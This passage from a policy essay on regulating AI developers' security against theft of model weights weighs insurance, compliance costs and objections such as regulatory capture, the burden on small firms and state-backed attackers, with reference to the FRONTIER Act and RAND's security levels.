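If fifteen developers contributed up to $1 billion each, they could cover $15 billion, less than a third of the $50 billion of harm to outsiders in the earlier example of a theft. Insurers also have very few past thefts of weights to use in setting a premium. And they may refuse to cover attacks by the attackers who matter most. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Like fines, insurance would suit containment failures better than theft. A law could start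 with containment failures and extend to theft once insurers had learned how to assess developers' security.

### What it would cost

Suppose the invented developer spent $7 million a year on its share of a regulator's budget, $5 million on continuous audits, and $8 million on hosting government testers and answering questions. The total of $20 million is about 0.07% of its revenue. A nuclear plant pays a larger share, since a large reactor sells perhaps $400 million of electricity a year and the NRC's yearly charge alone is more than 1% of that.

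Compliance costs more than checking. The security package in the earlier example cost $500 million a year, 25 times as much as the checking. Stricter access rules could also slow research. If they made research 5% less productive at a developer that spent $10 billion a year on it, the developer would lose another $500 million a year. Nobody has published a good measurement of this effect, and a regulator should try to get one before it sets requirements above SL3.

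These larger costs are mostly the costs of being secure, so a fine big enough to make the developer buy the package would impose them too. Inspection itself adds the $20 million, the cost of the regulator's mistakes and the cost of any measure that turns out to be useless.

### Objections

Security staff often complain that detailed rules turn into box-ticking. RAND cites a rule requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals, which makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus. Companies may also stop thinking about security once they have ticked every box. But a security manager who worked under the strict rules for classified information told RAND that their clarity made them easier to follow. Mitch and colleagues hope that developers would avoid a checklist mentality if they wrote the rules themselves, but the payment-card industry wrote its own rules and still certified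 insecure shops. Testing companies with realistic attacks is a better remedy, because they can't pass such a test with paperwork.

Rules also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements every year and to withdraw the licences of verifiers whose methods have become obsolete. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

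A regulator that works closely with a few rich companies may come to share their views, which political scientists call capture. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest, and with a yearly report to Congress on their independence. A verifier could also lose its licence if it had approved a developer whose protections turned out to be inadequate. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and injured people could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue companies themselves. A regulator couldn't safely show such groups a list of unrepaired weaknesses, but it could tell them which deadlines developers had missed. The FRONTIER Act's role for state attorneys general would also make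 capture harder, because a company would have to win over several enforcers.

Security requirements could burden small companies. According to Mitch and colleagues, many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees report that American security rules for contractors are a significant barrier to winning federal work, and some small businesses avoid defence work as a result. The FRONTIER Act's audits would spare small companies because they apply only to companies that have spent $1 billion on AI. Under RAND's strictest design, however, a company with revenue of $10 million and a model in the middle group would need a yearly audit. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000, or 3% of that revenue. Free government testing and advice, which American defence contractors can already get, would reduce the burden, but raising the lower threshold well above 10^23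 would reduce it more.

American developers might also lose ground to Chinese ones that face looser rules. This is a fair concern about measures that slow research, but weak security helps foreign rivals too. A competitor that steals a finished model avoids the whole cost of training it, and that saving could easily be worth more than a lead of a few weeks. Theft helps a rival less when the model is close to what anyone can already download, so regulators should concentrate the expensive measures on the few models that a rival couldn't easily match.

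The hardest objection is that no private company can keep out a determined state, so punishing one for failing is pointless. Nuclear law is partly based on the same reasoning. A 1967 rule exempts power plants from protecting themselves against attacks by an enemy of the United States, because that is the armed forces' job. This division works less well for AI. Soldiers can't intercept someone copying files from another continent, so the state has to help before the attack. Belfield expects developers to need support from intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5, and RAND suggests that agencies could share intelligence, test developers' defences and vet their staff.

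Imperfect defences are still useful against a state. They may force it to recruit an employee or use up a valuable security flaw it has kept secret, and they give the developer more time to notice the attack. The law can allow for these limits by requiring a developer to put the agreed measures in place and keep them working, rather than to defeat every attacker. A developer that met this duty would owe no fine if a foreign intelligence service broke in anyway, but it would still have to report the theft within 72 hours.
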